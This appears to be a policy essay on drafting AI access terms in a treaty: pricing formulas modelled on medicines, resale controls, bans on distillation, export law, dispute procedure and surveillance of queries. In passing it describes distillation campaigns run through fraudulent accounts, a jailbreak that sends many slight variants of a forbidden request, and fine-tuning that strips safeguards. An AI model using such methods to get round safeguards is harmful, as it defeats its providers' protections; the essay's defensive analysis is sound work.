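From 2002 Abbott Laboratories sold the HIV drug Kaletra to African and least developed countries for $500 per patient per year. It kept that price for seven years, during which no generic version cost less. In August 2009 the Clinton HIV/AIDS Initiative announced a generic at $470, and within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440. Moon and colleagues cite a review of more than 7,000 purchases between 2002 and 2007, which found that companies' tiered prices were 23% to 498% above the generic price for 15 of 18 HIV drugs.

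Countries outside Abbott's cheapest tier had to bargain one by one. Honduras paid $7,775 in 2006, about six times what Brazil paid, although average income in Honduras was a quarter of Brazil's. Brazil had a bigger market and could credibly threaten a compulsory licence, which lets other manufacturers make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2006 Abbott offered 40 middle-tier countries a price of $2,200, and cut this to $1,000 after Thailand issued a compulsory licence in January 2007.

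Canada's ability to build its own model gives it bargaining power, as Brazil's threat to produce generic medicines did, but Canada would give up that ability under the treaty. It should therefore settle the price formula before that commitment takes effect. Afterwards, the closest equivalent to a generic would be an open-weight model, which can hold the price down only for work it does nearly as well as the frontier model.

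Competition doesn't always produce the lowest price. Eli Lilly sold two tuberculosis drugs for less than generic companies could, because too few patients were receiving them for any other company to produce them on a large scale. One of the two, cycloserine, cost approved programmes $0.14 a capsule in 2001. After Lilly stopped making it in 2008, the price rose to $0.59. When a low price depends on one company's goodwill, a contract should guarantee it.

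### The pneumococcal vaccine: a price cap with a top-up

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to get pneumococcal vaccine to poor countries. They used an advance market commitment, a promise of a subsidy made before manufacturers have built the capacity to make the product. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose, and each received a share of the fund proportional to the supply it promised (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020).

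GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the projected need of 200 million. That entitled each company to $225 million, 15% of the fund. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, which covered about 64 million of the 300 million doses each company would deliver over ten years. Each company thus received $7 for roughly the first fifth of its doses and $3.50 for the rest.

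The pneumococcal vaccine had reached more than 150 million children by early 2020 and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those lives the vaccine would have saved without it. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

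Médecins Sans Frontières' Access Campaign (2020) objects that the negotiators set the price without good data on the manufacturers' costs. One estimate put the production cost at $1 to $3 a dose. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company will accept, which may be well above its production cost. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2, even if the lower offer carried only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. That argument is weaker for AI if the supplier state requires providers to serve recipients as a condition of their licences.

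Middle-income countries did worse. For three decades the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) had bought vaccines for Latin America under contracts that entitled it to the supplier's lowest price. When it could not get GSK's price for the poorest countries, it at first declined to buy, but later accepted $14.85 a dose. By early 2020 lower-income countries in the Americas were still paying $12 or more, while the price under the commitment had fallen to $2.90. Including such countries in the commitment might have saved more lives, but the manufacturers might also have demanded a higher price from everyone.

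### Patent Pool licences: a territory and a royalty

A third approach leaves the price to competing manufacturers. The Medicines Patent Pool, a non-profit, obtains licences from patent owners and sublicenses them to generic companies. Its 2014 agreement with ViiV Healthcare covers dolutegravir, an HIV drug, and 17 manufacturers have taken sublicences. They can make the drug anywhere and sell it in at least 95 countries. They pay ViiV no royalty in 82 of these countries, and in the other 13 they pay 5% (India, the Philippines, Vietnam and Moldova), 7.5% (eight countries, including Egypt, Indonesia and Ukraine) or 10% (Turkmenistan). IP-Watch's *MPP Drug Licencing Deal Brings Hope For Greater Access To HIV Treatments* (2014) explains that the original royalty tiers were based on each country's gross domestic product.

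The royalty is low enough that the buyer keeps most of the gains from competition, and nobody has to find out what the drug costs ViiV to make.

The territory still excludes Brazil, China and Thailand. Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Malaysia had to wait until November 2020 for a separate licence, which, according to Global Health Progress' *ViiV Healthcare*, let generic companies sell well below local prices while respecting ViiV's own tiers. In the 13 royalty countries, generic companies may sell only to the public sector, but poor patients don't always get their medicines there. Moon and colleagues report that over 70% of the market for tuberculosis drugs in India and the Philippines was private. An AI clause that discounted only government accounts would similarly miss a village clinic run by a charity or a local doctor.

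An AI treaty could copy the Medicines Patent Pool by having a developer license its model's weights to several data-centre companies, which would run them in sealed hardware. The companies could pay the developer a royalty and compete on the price of running the model. Letting several companies resell the developer's own service does much less to create price competition. In November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the same standard price for that model from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

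### What providers charge in 2026

That price was $8 per million input tokens, which the user sends, and $40 per million output tokens, which the model writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2. If a hospital sent Fable 10,000 tokens of a patient's notes and got back a 1,000-token summary, it would pay 12 cents. The same summary from Anthropic's smallest current model, Haiku 5.5, would cost 0.15 cents. The choice of model can therefore change the bill far more than any likely regional discount, but an access clause exists mainly to guarantee access to the more expensive model.

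Anthropic's published API prices are in US dollars and do not vary by the customer's country, though it may offer volume discounts. It charges 10% more to keep processing inside the United States, so a Canadian hospital that wanted this would pay $8.80 and $44. If the parties choose an installation in the supplier state, the treaty should specify who pays any such surcharge.

Subscription prices for individuals vary a little more. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues found that ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries. India has since had cheaper offers. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Go was free there for a year from November 2025 and then cost ₹399 a month. The free year is a promotion to win customers, and the company can end it once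 it has enough. Anthropic introduced prices in rupees in mid-2026, starting at ₹1,999 a month for Claude Pro on annual billing, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Introduces Indian Prices For Claude AI Subscriptions* (2026). Begeek's *Claude ajuste ses prix en Inde, mais le paiement coince encore là-bas* (2026) notes that these prices were higher than the American ones, even though India was Claude's second-largest market.

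### Five ways to write the price

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens at home and a low-tier price of $5 in some poor states. Serving a million more tokens costs it $4 in electricity, staff and wear on its chips, which is its marginal cost. These figures are invented and ignore the difference between input and output tokens.

| Formula | Price per million tokens in the example |
|---|---|
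| Market price | $10 |
| Cost plus a 10% margin | $4.40 |
| Lowest price charged to anyone | $5 |
| Scaled to national income | $7 for a state at half the reference income |
| Free allowance, full price above it | $0, then $10; $5 on average if half the use is free |

The market price is simple, and Canada can afford it, but the provider could raise it for foreign customers once they have no alternative. Capping it at what comparable American customers pay removes most of that risk, because the company would have to raise prices at home too. The cap also falls when American prices do. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 at $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, and its stronger successor was a fifth cheaper by November. If a treaty fixed a dollar price for ten years, as the vaccine contracts did, recipients would soon be overpaying.

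A price set at cost plus a margin depends on what counts as cost. If the provider may add $5 per million tokens for training the model, the price, including the margin, rises from $4.40 to $9.90, which leaves little discount. A recipient that has agreed not to train models has some reason to contribute to the training it relies on, so the treaty should state explicitly how much it contributes.

A right to the lowest price can discourage discounts for poor states. Suppose Canada has this right and pays $10 per million tokens, and the provider offers a poor state a price of $5. The provider would earn $1 on each million tokens it sold to the poor state, but it would have to cut Canada's price to $5 too. If Canada bought ten times as much as the poor state, the provider would lose $50 for every $1 it earned, and it would probably withdraw the discount. The clause could avoid this by entitling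 Canada only to the lowest price charged to states of equal or higher income.

Income scaling avoids a sudden jump in price between one tier and the next. In the example, the price starts at the $4 marginal cost and rises with income per person, reaching $10 at a reference level. A state at half that level pays $7 and one at a sixth pays $5. The formula therefore sets a price for middle-income states too. However, average income is a poor measure of inequality within a country, and because the formula considers only income, Canada would get no discount for closing its programme.

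The parties can set each state's free allowance according to what that state gives up, which rewards restraint directly. States still pay the full price for use above the allowance, so a ministry has a reason not to waste tokens. A state that uses twice its allowance pays an average of $5 per million tokens, the same as in the low tier, but still pays $10 for its next million.

For most treaties a ceiling at the domestic price, with income scaling below it, seems the best starting point:

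> A Provider shall not charge users in a Recipient State more than it charges comparable users in the Supplier State for the same model and speed. If income per person in the Recipient State is below the level in Annex D, the Provider shall reduce the price under the formula in that Annex, but not below its audited marginal cost. The Supplier State shall compensate the Provider for the reduction.

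### Who checks the cost

Someone other than the provider should also calculate the provider's cost. In 2001 Novartis offered a malaria drug to developing countries at what it called cost, $2.40 a course. The price stayed there for five years, then fell to $1.80 once a generic version became eligible for donor funding and to $1.50 after a rival treatment appeared at $1.00. Production may have become cheaper, but nobody outside the company could verify that. Gilead did better in 2009 with a drug for visceral leishmaniasis. It set a price of $18 a vial, promised to update the price every year in line with production cost, and accepted a ceiling of $20.

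The Medicines Patent Pool's *Fourth Amendment and Restatement Agreement* (2025) sets out routine checks on royalties and sales. Every quarter, the Pool verifies the calculations behind at least 20% of royalty payments. It also reads the tender documents before approving sales in royalty countries. If it has reasonable cause to suspect a breach, it must audit the manufacturer at the Pool's expense.

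A treaty body could appoint an accounting firm on similar terms. The firm would see the provider's books in confidence and publish only the marginal cost of each model owed under the treaty. It would need rules for two items that a provider could easily use to inflate that cost: what the provider charges itself for chips it makes or owns, and how many hours a day it assumes those chips are busy. Under the clause above, an error matters only for the poorest recipients, because everyone else pays more than marginal cost.

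### Resale and scarce chips

The gap between the $10 full price and the $5 low tier makes resale profitable. A trader with a low-tier account could buy at $5 and sell to an American firm at $8. The trader makes $3, the firm saves $2, and the provider earns a $1 margin instead of $6.

| One million tokens sold | Provider's margin after $4 cost | Effect of the low tier on profit |
|---|---|---|
| At full price | $6 | None |
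| At the low tier, to a user who would not have paid $10 | $1 | $1 gain |
| At the low tier, then resold to a customer who would have paid $10 | $1 | $5 loss |
| At the low tier, on chips that a full-price customer was waiting for | $1 | $5 loss |

Each low-tier batch resold to a full-price customer cancels the profit from five that aren't, so the low tier loses money once more than a sixth of its sales are resold this way.

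AI differs most from pills in the last row. A drug factory with spare capacity can make cheap pills for one country without taking any from another. Each AI query uses chip time, so when every chip is busy, a $5 query displaces a $10 one. If low-tier demand is steady through the day, the provider loses money on it once its chips are full for more than four hours in 24. Unless the reserved share has priority, a provider in that position would serve its discounted customers last.

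Providers already charge more for urgent work. Anthropic halves its price for batches of work that can wait and doubles it for its fast mode. OpenAI does the same, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), and also takes 30% off if it has up to two hours to finish the work and 40% off if it has up to eight. A treaty could give poor states their deepest discount on work that can wait, such as translating old medical records overnight, and keep the more expensive peak hours for emergency departments.

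The supplier state should pay the top-up for peak hours, which is $5 per million tokens in the example, because it gains most from the recipients' restraint. With a plain subsidy per dose, a monopolist could collect the whole vaccine fund slowly from a small factory. The supplier state should therefore tie its payments to chips that the provider keeps available for recipients.

Drug companies use packaging and paperwork to keep discounted medicines out of higher-priced markets. GSK sold its pneumococcal vaccine in two-dose vials to the poorest countries and in single doses to the Pan American Health Organization. Manufacturers licensed by the Medicines Patent Pool must mark packs as not for private sale in countries where royalties apply. Medicines can still be resold abroad without the manufacturer's knowledge, whereas an AI provider can inspect the account behind every API query. An account's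 apparent location is weak evidence on its own because, as Dennis and colleagues note, users can appear to be in a country with lower prices by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN). Checking that an account belongs to a real hospital, for example, and capping its discounted use at what a hospital of that size plausibly needs would catch most large-scale resale.

Rebates would make resale even less attractive. *Innovative Approaches to Increase Access to Medicines in Developing Countries* describes confidential rebates that companies use to keep cheap drugs from flowing back to rich countries. Rebates for AI access would not need to be confidential. The hospital's health ministry would pay $10 and get $5 back after the provider had confirmed who used the tokens. A trader would therefore have to pay full price up front and pass that check to get the rebate.

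Account checks can't determine whether selling a product built on the model counts as resale. A software company in a low-tier state might build a medical assistant on $5 tokens and sell it to American clinics. Many poor states hope AI will bring them this kind of industry, but the company would undercut an American competitor that pays $10. The clause could let such companies pay the low-tier price for tokens that serve customers at home and require them to pay the full price for tokens that serve customers abroad.

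## Restricting what a recipient state may do with the model

A supplier that promises Canada a capable model at a fair price will still want to limit what Canadians do with it. An American draft would probably ban four things:

- weapons work and offensive hacking, because the model could help someone attack the supplier or its allies
- passing access to third states, because a state that had accepted no restraint could then get the model through Canada
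- distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of its abilities
- using the model for frontier AI research.

A supplier would want the bans on weapons work and transfer for any dangerous export. It needs the bans on distillation and AI research because Canada could otherwise use the model to rebuild the capability it gave up in exchange for access.

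### How access could undo the restraint

Canada has promised to limit the computing power its laboratories use for training. Distillation produces a more capable model from the same amount of computing, because the new model learns from the answers of a model that an American company has already spent heavily to develop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a way to mimic frontier capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost. A Canadian laboratory could stay under a cap of 10²⁶ operations and still come much closer to the frontier than the parties expected, and inspectors who counted its chips would find no violation.

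Using the model for research is slower. But a model that chooses experiments as efficiently as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests could do some of the work of the engineers Canada lost under the restraint. Any better training methods it found would help Canada even under the cap.

Both bans need limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier laboratories routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A Canadian hospital might have a frontier model label 50,000 radiology reports, then train a small model on the labels to sort new reports on its own machines. This does not weaken the restraint, yet Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids it without permission, because it covers training any AI model on Claude's outputs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) applies only to models intended as substitutes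 for OpenAI's own, but it covers more activities, including using a model to grade answers or select training data.

A treaty could borrow OpenAI's list of prohibited activities, but it should forbid them only for systems above an agreed size or ability, because its purpose is to protect the restraint rather than a company's market. Below that level, the treaty should override the company's ban, perhaps only for models that the hospital keeps for its own use.

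The research ban should allow safety testing, or Canada's own institute could not examine the models it receives. The ban will be hard to enforce because an engineer who asks for help with a weather model's training code may look much like one who is training a language model. Inspection of large computing clusters therefore has to remain the main check.

### What providers have disclosed about distillation

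OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to a memo reported by Taipei Times (2026). Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April, Mahmood testified to the same House committee that all the major American AI companies, including Google and xAI, had made such accusations.

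In October Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new defences had cut data harvesting by 90 to 99%. US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the leading open-weight model. If the reduction lasts, open-weight models might fall further behind because their developers would have less to copy, and treaty access would then be worth more to Canada.

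The laboratories that Anthropic named had no right to use Claude, so their accounts were a breach regardless of what they asked it. A recipient's accounts would be legitimate, and the number of queries would be very weak evidence of distillation. If 100,000 Canadian doctors and nurses each sent the model ten queries a day, they would exceed DeepSeek's total within the first day and reach 16 million exchanges in 16 days. Under a treaty that treated high volume as evidence of distillation, this ordinary medical use would be flagged as a violation.

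### Company rules and a government user

Providers' policies offer useful wording, but companies wrote them for customers they can stop serving. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to change its terms on 30 days' notice. OpenAI published its current usage rules on 21 October 2026 and applied them from 20 November. Canada should not accept a treaty right if a company can change its terms within a month.

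OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the company's contract with the US government refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law does not loosen the limits. A treaty could fix the permitted uses in the same way, which would also stop a provider from narrowing them on its own.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | What a treaty should settle |
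|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bars designing, producing or operating them | Bars developing, procuring or using them | Which weapons work is banned, and which military support work is not |
| Hacking | Bars it without the system owner's permission | Bars malicious or abusive activity | That a government may test its own systems and those of utilities that agree |
| Intelligence | May agree special terms with certain governments | Requires OpenAI's approval | Which agencies qualify, without a company's case-by-case consent |
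| Police work | Bars decisions on whom to investigate, charge or release | Requires OpenAI's approval | That the recipient's own law governs, within agreed limits |
| Training other models | Requires permission | Bars substitutes for its own models | The size or ability above which the ban applies |
| Passing on access | Bars unauthorised resale | Requires approval for intermediaries | That a central IT agency may serve other ministries |

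Some of the company's rules are sensible. If Canada's immigration ministry had Claude recommend the outcome of asylum cases, Anthropic would require the ministry to have a qualified person review each recommendation and to tell the applicant about the AI's role. But Canadians would expect their parliament to write those rules. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes how the company already makes exceptions to its policy that let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence. Anthropic chooses those agencies, whereas under a treaty the two states would agree on them.

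The treaty should also contain any ownership test used to exclude businesses linked to particular regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) denies service to any business more than half owned by firms from places the company does not serve, such as China. Anthropic's reason is that governments there can compel these firms to share data or help intelligence services. An Ontario mine with a Chinese firm as majority owner would therefore get no access, even if Canada had signed the treaty. A supplier can fairly worry that foreign ownership could be used to get around the ban on transfer. But if the test were left out of the treaty, a provider could reduce the number of eligible Canadian users by changing its own list of excluded regions.

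### Terms to borrow from nuclear agreements

The United States has long imposed use restrictions on foreign governments through its nuclear cooperation agreements. Lawyers call these agreements 123 agreements, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them before the country exports reactors or fuel. U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lists the guarantees the other state must normally give, and several would suit an access clause.

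Under a US nuclear cooperation agreement, the recipient promises not to use what it receives for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for "any other military purpose". It also promises not to transfer material or facilities beyond its control without American consent, and not to enrich or reprocess the material without prior approval. The nearest AI equivalent to reprocessing would be further training of licensed weights, which can remove a model's safeguards.

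The best precedent for distillation is the guarantee that if a recipient uses sensitive American nuclear technology to build a new facility, the same conditions apply to that facility. An access clause could likewise apply its restrictions to any model trained on a supplied model's outputs. A Canadian laboratory that broke the ban on distillation would then gain less from it, because Canada could not lawfully sell the resulting model abroad or put it to a forbidden use.

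Retransfer consent is harder to copy from nuclear agreements. Suppose a Toronto company builds a medical assistant on the supplied model and wants to sell it to clinics in Jamaica. If Canada has to ask Washington about each sale, the United States can demand something in return each time. Advance consent for listed countries and purposes avoids this. The United States gave Japan such consent in a 123 agreement, but GAO's *B-230201* (1988), an opinion from Congress's audit office, found that it did not meet the Atomic Energy Act's requirements on retransfer and reprocessing. The agreement took effect that year anyway. To avoid a similar dispute, the supplier's implementing law should expressly allow advance consent.

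The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* describes the safeguards on transferred nuclear material and equipment as continuing in perpetuity, even after the agreement ends. Canada could accept equally lasting safeguards on model weights it still holds, but it should refuse to stay bound by the research ban after the supplier stops supplying Canada.

On supply itself, these agreements are a poor model. According to *123 Agreements*, they typically do not commit the United States to any specific exports. A drafter who copied only their restrictions would leave out what Canada is bargaining for. Combined with a duty to deliver, the restrictions might read:

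> The Recipient State shall ensure that no user in its jurisdiction uses a Qualifying Model to develop weapons listed in Annex E, to enter computer systems without authority, or to train or help design an AI system above the limit in Annex A. The same restrictions apply to any system that a user trains in breach of this Article. The Recipient State shall not permit access from other states without the Supplier State's consent. The Supplier State consents to access for the states and purposes listed in Annex F.

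### Military and intelligence use

That text omits the nuclear phrase "any other military purpose" because the phrase would forbid too much. Even nuclear negotiators have had to qualify it, and at least one 123 agreement lets a military base draw electricity from a grid that the supplied reactors feed. An army can use a language model for payroll, translation and repair schedules as well as for choosing targets. A ban on all military use would stop a Canadian army doctor from using the model to summarise the kind of notes a civilian doctor may summarise with it.

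Canada can also object that the United States uses the same models for purposes it would forbid Canada. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that American national security agencies used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, insisted on only two exclusions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department threatened to drop the company over them. Two days later, OpenAI published contract terms that let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's principles for such partnerships do not rule out offensive military operations.

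Under a civilian-only clause, Canada would give up its own means of obtaining a military model while American officers used theirs to plan operations. States without nuclear weapons accepted a similar inequality under the NPT, but that applied to one class of weapon, whereas this would apply to most of an army's desk work.

The supplier answers that it cannot know who will govern a recipient in ten years or whom that state's army will fight. If the treaty has many recipients, some may go to war with each other. These risks are a good reason not to promise combat uses to every recipient, but a much weaker reason to refuse them to an ally whose forces already plan alongside American ones. OpenAI expects to prioritize key US allies and partners.

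Separate rules for allies and other recipients would probably work better than a single rule. All recipients could use the model for military medicine, logistics, translation and the defence of their own networks. Allies could also use it for any purpose the provider supports for the supplier's own forces, under the same limits. The nuclear statute makes a comparable distinction by exempting a separate class of defence agreements from the guarantee against military use.

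Copying the American limits word for word would not be enough. OpenAI's contract forbids deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons", which protects few Canadians. OpenAI also checks compliance through its own monitoring and security-cleared staff. If it did the same in Ottawa, an American company would learn what Canadian officers were working on.

### When an answer counts as an export

Even if the treaty permits a use, American export law may still forbid the model's output. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical information about defence articles, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control technology with both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both sets of regulations apply to text a model generates, because they define controlled information by its content,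 regardless of who or what wrote it.

The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers. Its researchers asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably fall under ITAR in at least one category of defence article, though the researchers did not build anything to check the information's accuracy.

The provider is most likely the exporter, since it decides who gets access. It can be liable under civil law even if a user tricked the model. Both sets of export rules exempt published information, but this only partly helps the provider, because a model can combine public facts into something no one has published, and a reply to one user is not a publication. The provider also can't reliably classify each answer or confirm where each user is. Just Security notes that the responsible agencies had given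 no authoritative guidance. A cautious provider might therefore refuse a Canadian engineer's question about air-traffic radar even though it was free to answer.

Nationality matters as well as location, because American law can treat the release of controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied this approach to whole models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order covered foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic shut out every customer instead of sorting them by nationality. The law firm warns that such controls can cover software that sends requests automatically, as well as people who log in.

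Suppose Canada's tax ministry has built Fable into the program that drafts replies to taxpayers. Almost everyone at the ministry is a foreign national under American law, so a similar order would stop the program. Officials would have to find every system that calls the model, including any that switches to the newest version automatically, and check that a substitute meets their privacy and accuracy rules. They need a register of these systems before they rely on the model.

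The ministry would also take on duties under American law. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from giving access to people or countries when US law prohibits it, so the ministry might have to check its staff and contractors against American sanctions lists. Treating employees differently by nationality could conflict with Canadian anti-discrimination law.

The supplier state can remove most of these problems with a standing export licence. The licence would cover answers to all authorised users in the recipient state, whatever their nationality, except on a short list of technical subjects. It should also protect from liability any provider that has applied the agreed safeguards, because providers would otherwise still have a reason to refuse too many requests.

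### From suspicion to a finding

Under its ordinary contract, Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the rules. If the two sides can't settle the dispute within 45 days, either can take it to a single arbitrator, who would sit in San Francisco for a Canadian customer. OpenAI lets users appeal to OpenAI. Neither arrangement suits an accusation that a state has broken a treaty, so the treaty needs its own procedure:

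1. Canada certifies the ministries, hospitals and companies that may hold accounts, and the provider verifies their identity. Each account then has a named body responsible for it.
2. The provider looks for suspect use, within the treaty's confidentiality rules. It may block the account concerned at once, but no other Canadian account.
3. Within two days of blocking an account, the provider sends notice to a designated Canadian authority and to the treaty body. The notice identifies the account, the rule and the evidence.
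4. Canada has 14 days to investigate and explain. It might show that the queries came from a new hospital programme, or admit that a company had misused its account and report what it has done about it.
5. If the explanation does not settle the matter, a panel decides within 30 days whether a breach occurred and who committed it.

The last decision matters because a state should not lose access over one company's misconduct. The panel should find against Canada itself only if a public body committed the breach, or if the government knew about it and failed to act. The rules on suspension would then determine the consequences.

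Neither the provider nor the supplier state should decide whether a recipient has distilled the model. The provider has the evidence, but it has a commercial interest in calling a possible competitor's work distillation. The supplier state's agencies can investigate, but the recipient state is unlikely to accept their conclusions. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing. The same month, Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

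A panel of three technical experts would be more credible. Each state would choose one expert, and those two would choose the third. The supplier state should have to prove the breach. Providers will be reluctant to reveal how they detected it, since that would help the next offender, so the experts could examine the evidence in confidence on the provider's premises. If the provider refuses to show the evidence, the panel should make no finding. The procedure takes at most 46 days from the block, and the wait does the supplier little harm because the suspect account is already closed.

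## Keeping a state's queries confidential from the state that hosts the model

A provider can catch a Canadian account distilling its model, or using it for hacking, only if a person or an automated system reads the account's queries. This hardly matters for a school, but suppose Canada's foreign ministry is preparing for talks with Washington on softwood lumber. An official gives an American model three fallback positions and asks which one the Americans would accept. The query reveals how far Canada will give way, and it goes to a company that must obey the US government.

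### The path of one query

The ministry's software encrypts the query before sending it. Anyone who taps the cable learns who sent it, when, and roughly how long it is, but not what it says. The provider, or a cloud company that resells the model, decrypts the query at a gateway and checks the account.

While the model runs, the query, the answer and the model's stored calculations about the conversation normally sit unencrypted in the machine's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the software that manages the machine can read all of this, as can someone with physical access to the machine. A safety filter also reads the query, and a copy may go into a log.

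| Point on the path | What is readable | Who could read or keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Cable to the data centre | Sender, time and size | Network companies; any agency that taps the cable |
| Gateway | The whole query | The provider; a cloud company or reseller, if it runs the gateway |
| Machine running the model | The query and the answer | The provider; the cloud operator |
| Safety filter | The query and the answer | The provider |
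| Log | Weeks of queries and answers | Whoever holds the keys; the provider's reviewers, if the filter flags something |

Once a query leaves the cable, the host government doesn't need direct access to the systems that handle it. It can order whichever company runs the gateway, the machine, the filter or the log to hand over the data it holds or to start copying incoming data.

### What the host government can demand

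Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies order American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court approves the general procedures each year, but not the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. American law counts information needed to conduct foreign affairs as foreign intelligence, so a foreign government's lumber negotiator could be a target.

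In 2024, Congress widened the definition of the companies covered. According to CyberScoop, the aim was reportedly to reach data centres, though this has not been officially disclosed. An order might therefore go to the company that owns the building as well as the one that runs the model.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting data until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Congress is arguing over whether a renewed law should require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans' messages, a reform that would not protect Canadians.

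Canada's foreign ministry would gain little even if Congress never renewed Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that US intelligence agencies would then generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or the agent of one. This would make it harder to spy on a Toronto mining company, but a foreign ministry is part of a foreign power by definition.

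Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the data's location matters much less than who can decrypt it, so Canada largely cannot avoid these laws by keeping the data at home. The section the Act added to American law, U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal process. But if an American company stores the ministry's log in Montreal and its engineers can decrypt the log from California, an American court can order them to do so.

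Moving the data out of the United States may even remove a safeguard, because the FISA court mainly oversees collection inside the country. American agencies can spy on foreigners abroad under Executive Order 12333 without that court's approval.

Chinese law creates a similar risk for a state that uses models hosted by Chinese companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police and state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. Neither law covers data stored abroad as explicitly as the CLOUD Act does. But both impose duties on the company itself, so a Chinese provider with servers in Montreal would find it hard to refuse its own government. Canada can avoid this problem by downloading a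 Chinese open-weight model and running it on its own machines.

A treaty can prohibit such demands directly:

> The Supplier State shall not require or ask any person to disclose or copy the content of a Protected Query, or to change software or hardware in order to obtain it. Requests for evidence in criminal cases shall go to the Recipient State. The Supplier State shall enact any law needed to give this Article effect.

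The last sentence gives an American company legal grounds to refuse an order that the treaty forbids, which it might otherwise have to obey. But intelligence orders are secret, so Canada would probably learn of a breach only through a leak. The ministry shouldn't send its fallback positions relying on this promise alone.

### Finding misuse means reading the queries

Many business customers formerly avoided logs through zero data retention, under which the provider deletes each query after answering it. Even then, an agency could order the provider to copy new queries as they arrived, and OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

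Anthropic withdrew the option for its strongest models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires customers of these models to let their queries and answers be stored for 30 days. The rule also applies to access through other companies' clouds, but for customers of Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Agent Platform, the stored data stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic wanted to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. In one common method, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each version may look like a harmless mistake, and the attack shows up only when a filter compares them. Espionage campaigns can also be spread over many requests.

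By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The company automatically deletes conversations after 30 days unless the system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. The legal exception matters most to a foreign ministry, because a single order could reach a month of its work. If 5,000 officials each send 20 queries a day, the company stores three million of the ministry's queries at any time.

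Anthropic knew that customers would dislike its data-logging requirement. In a report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company said it expected the rule to "pose real risks to our business success". Anthropic still considered the rule essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

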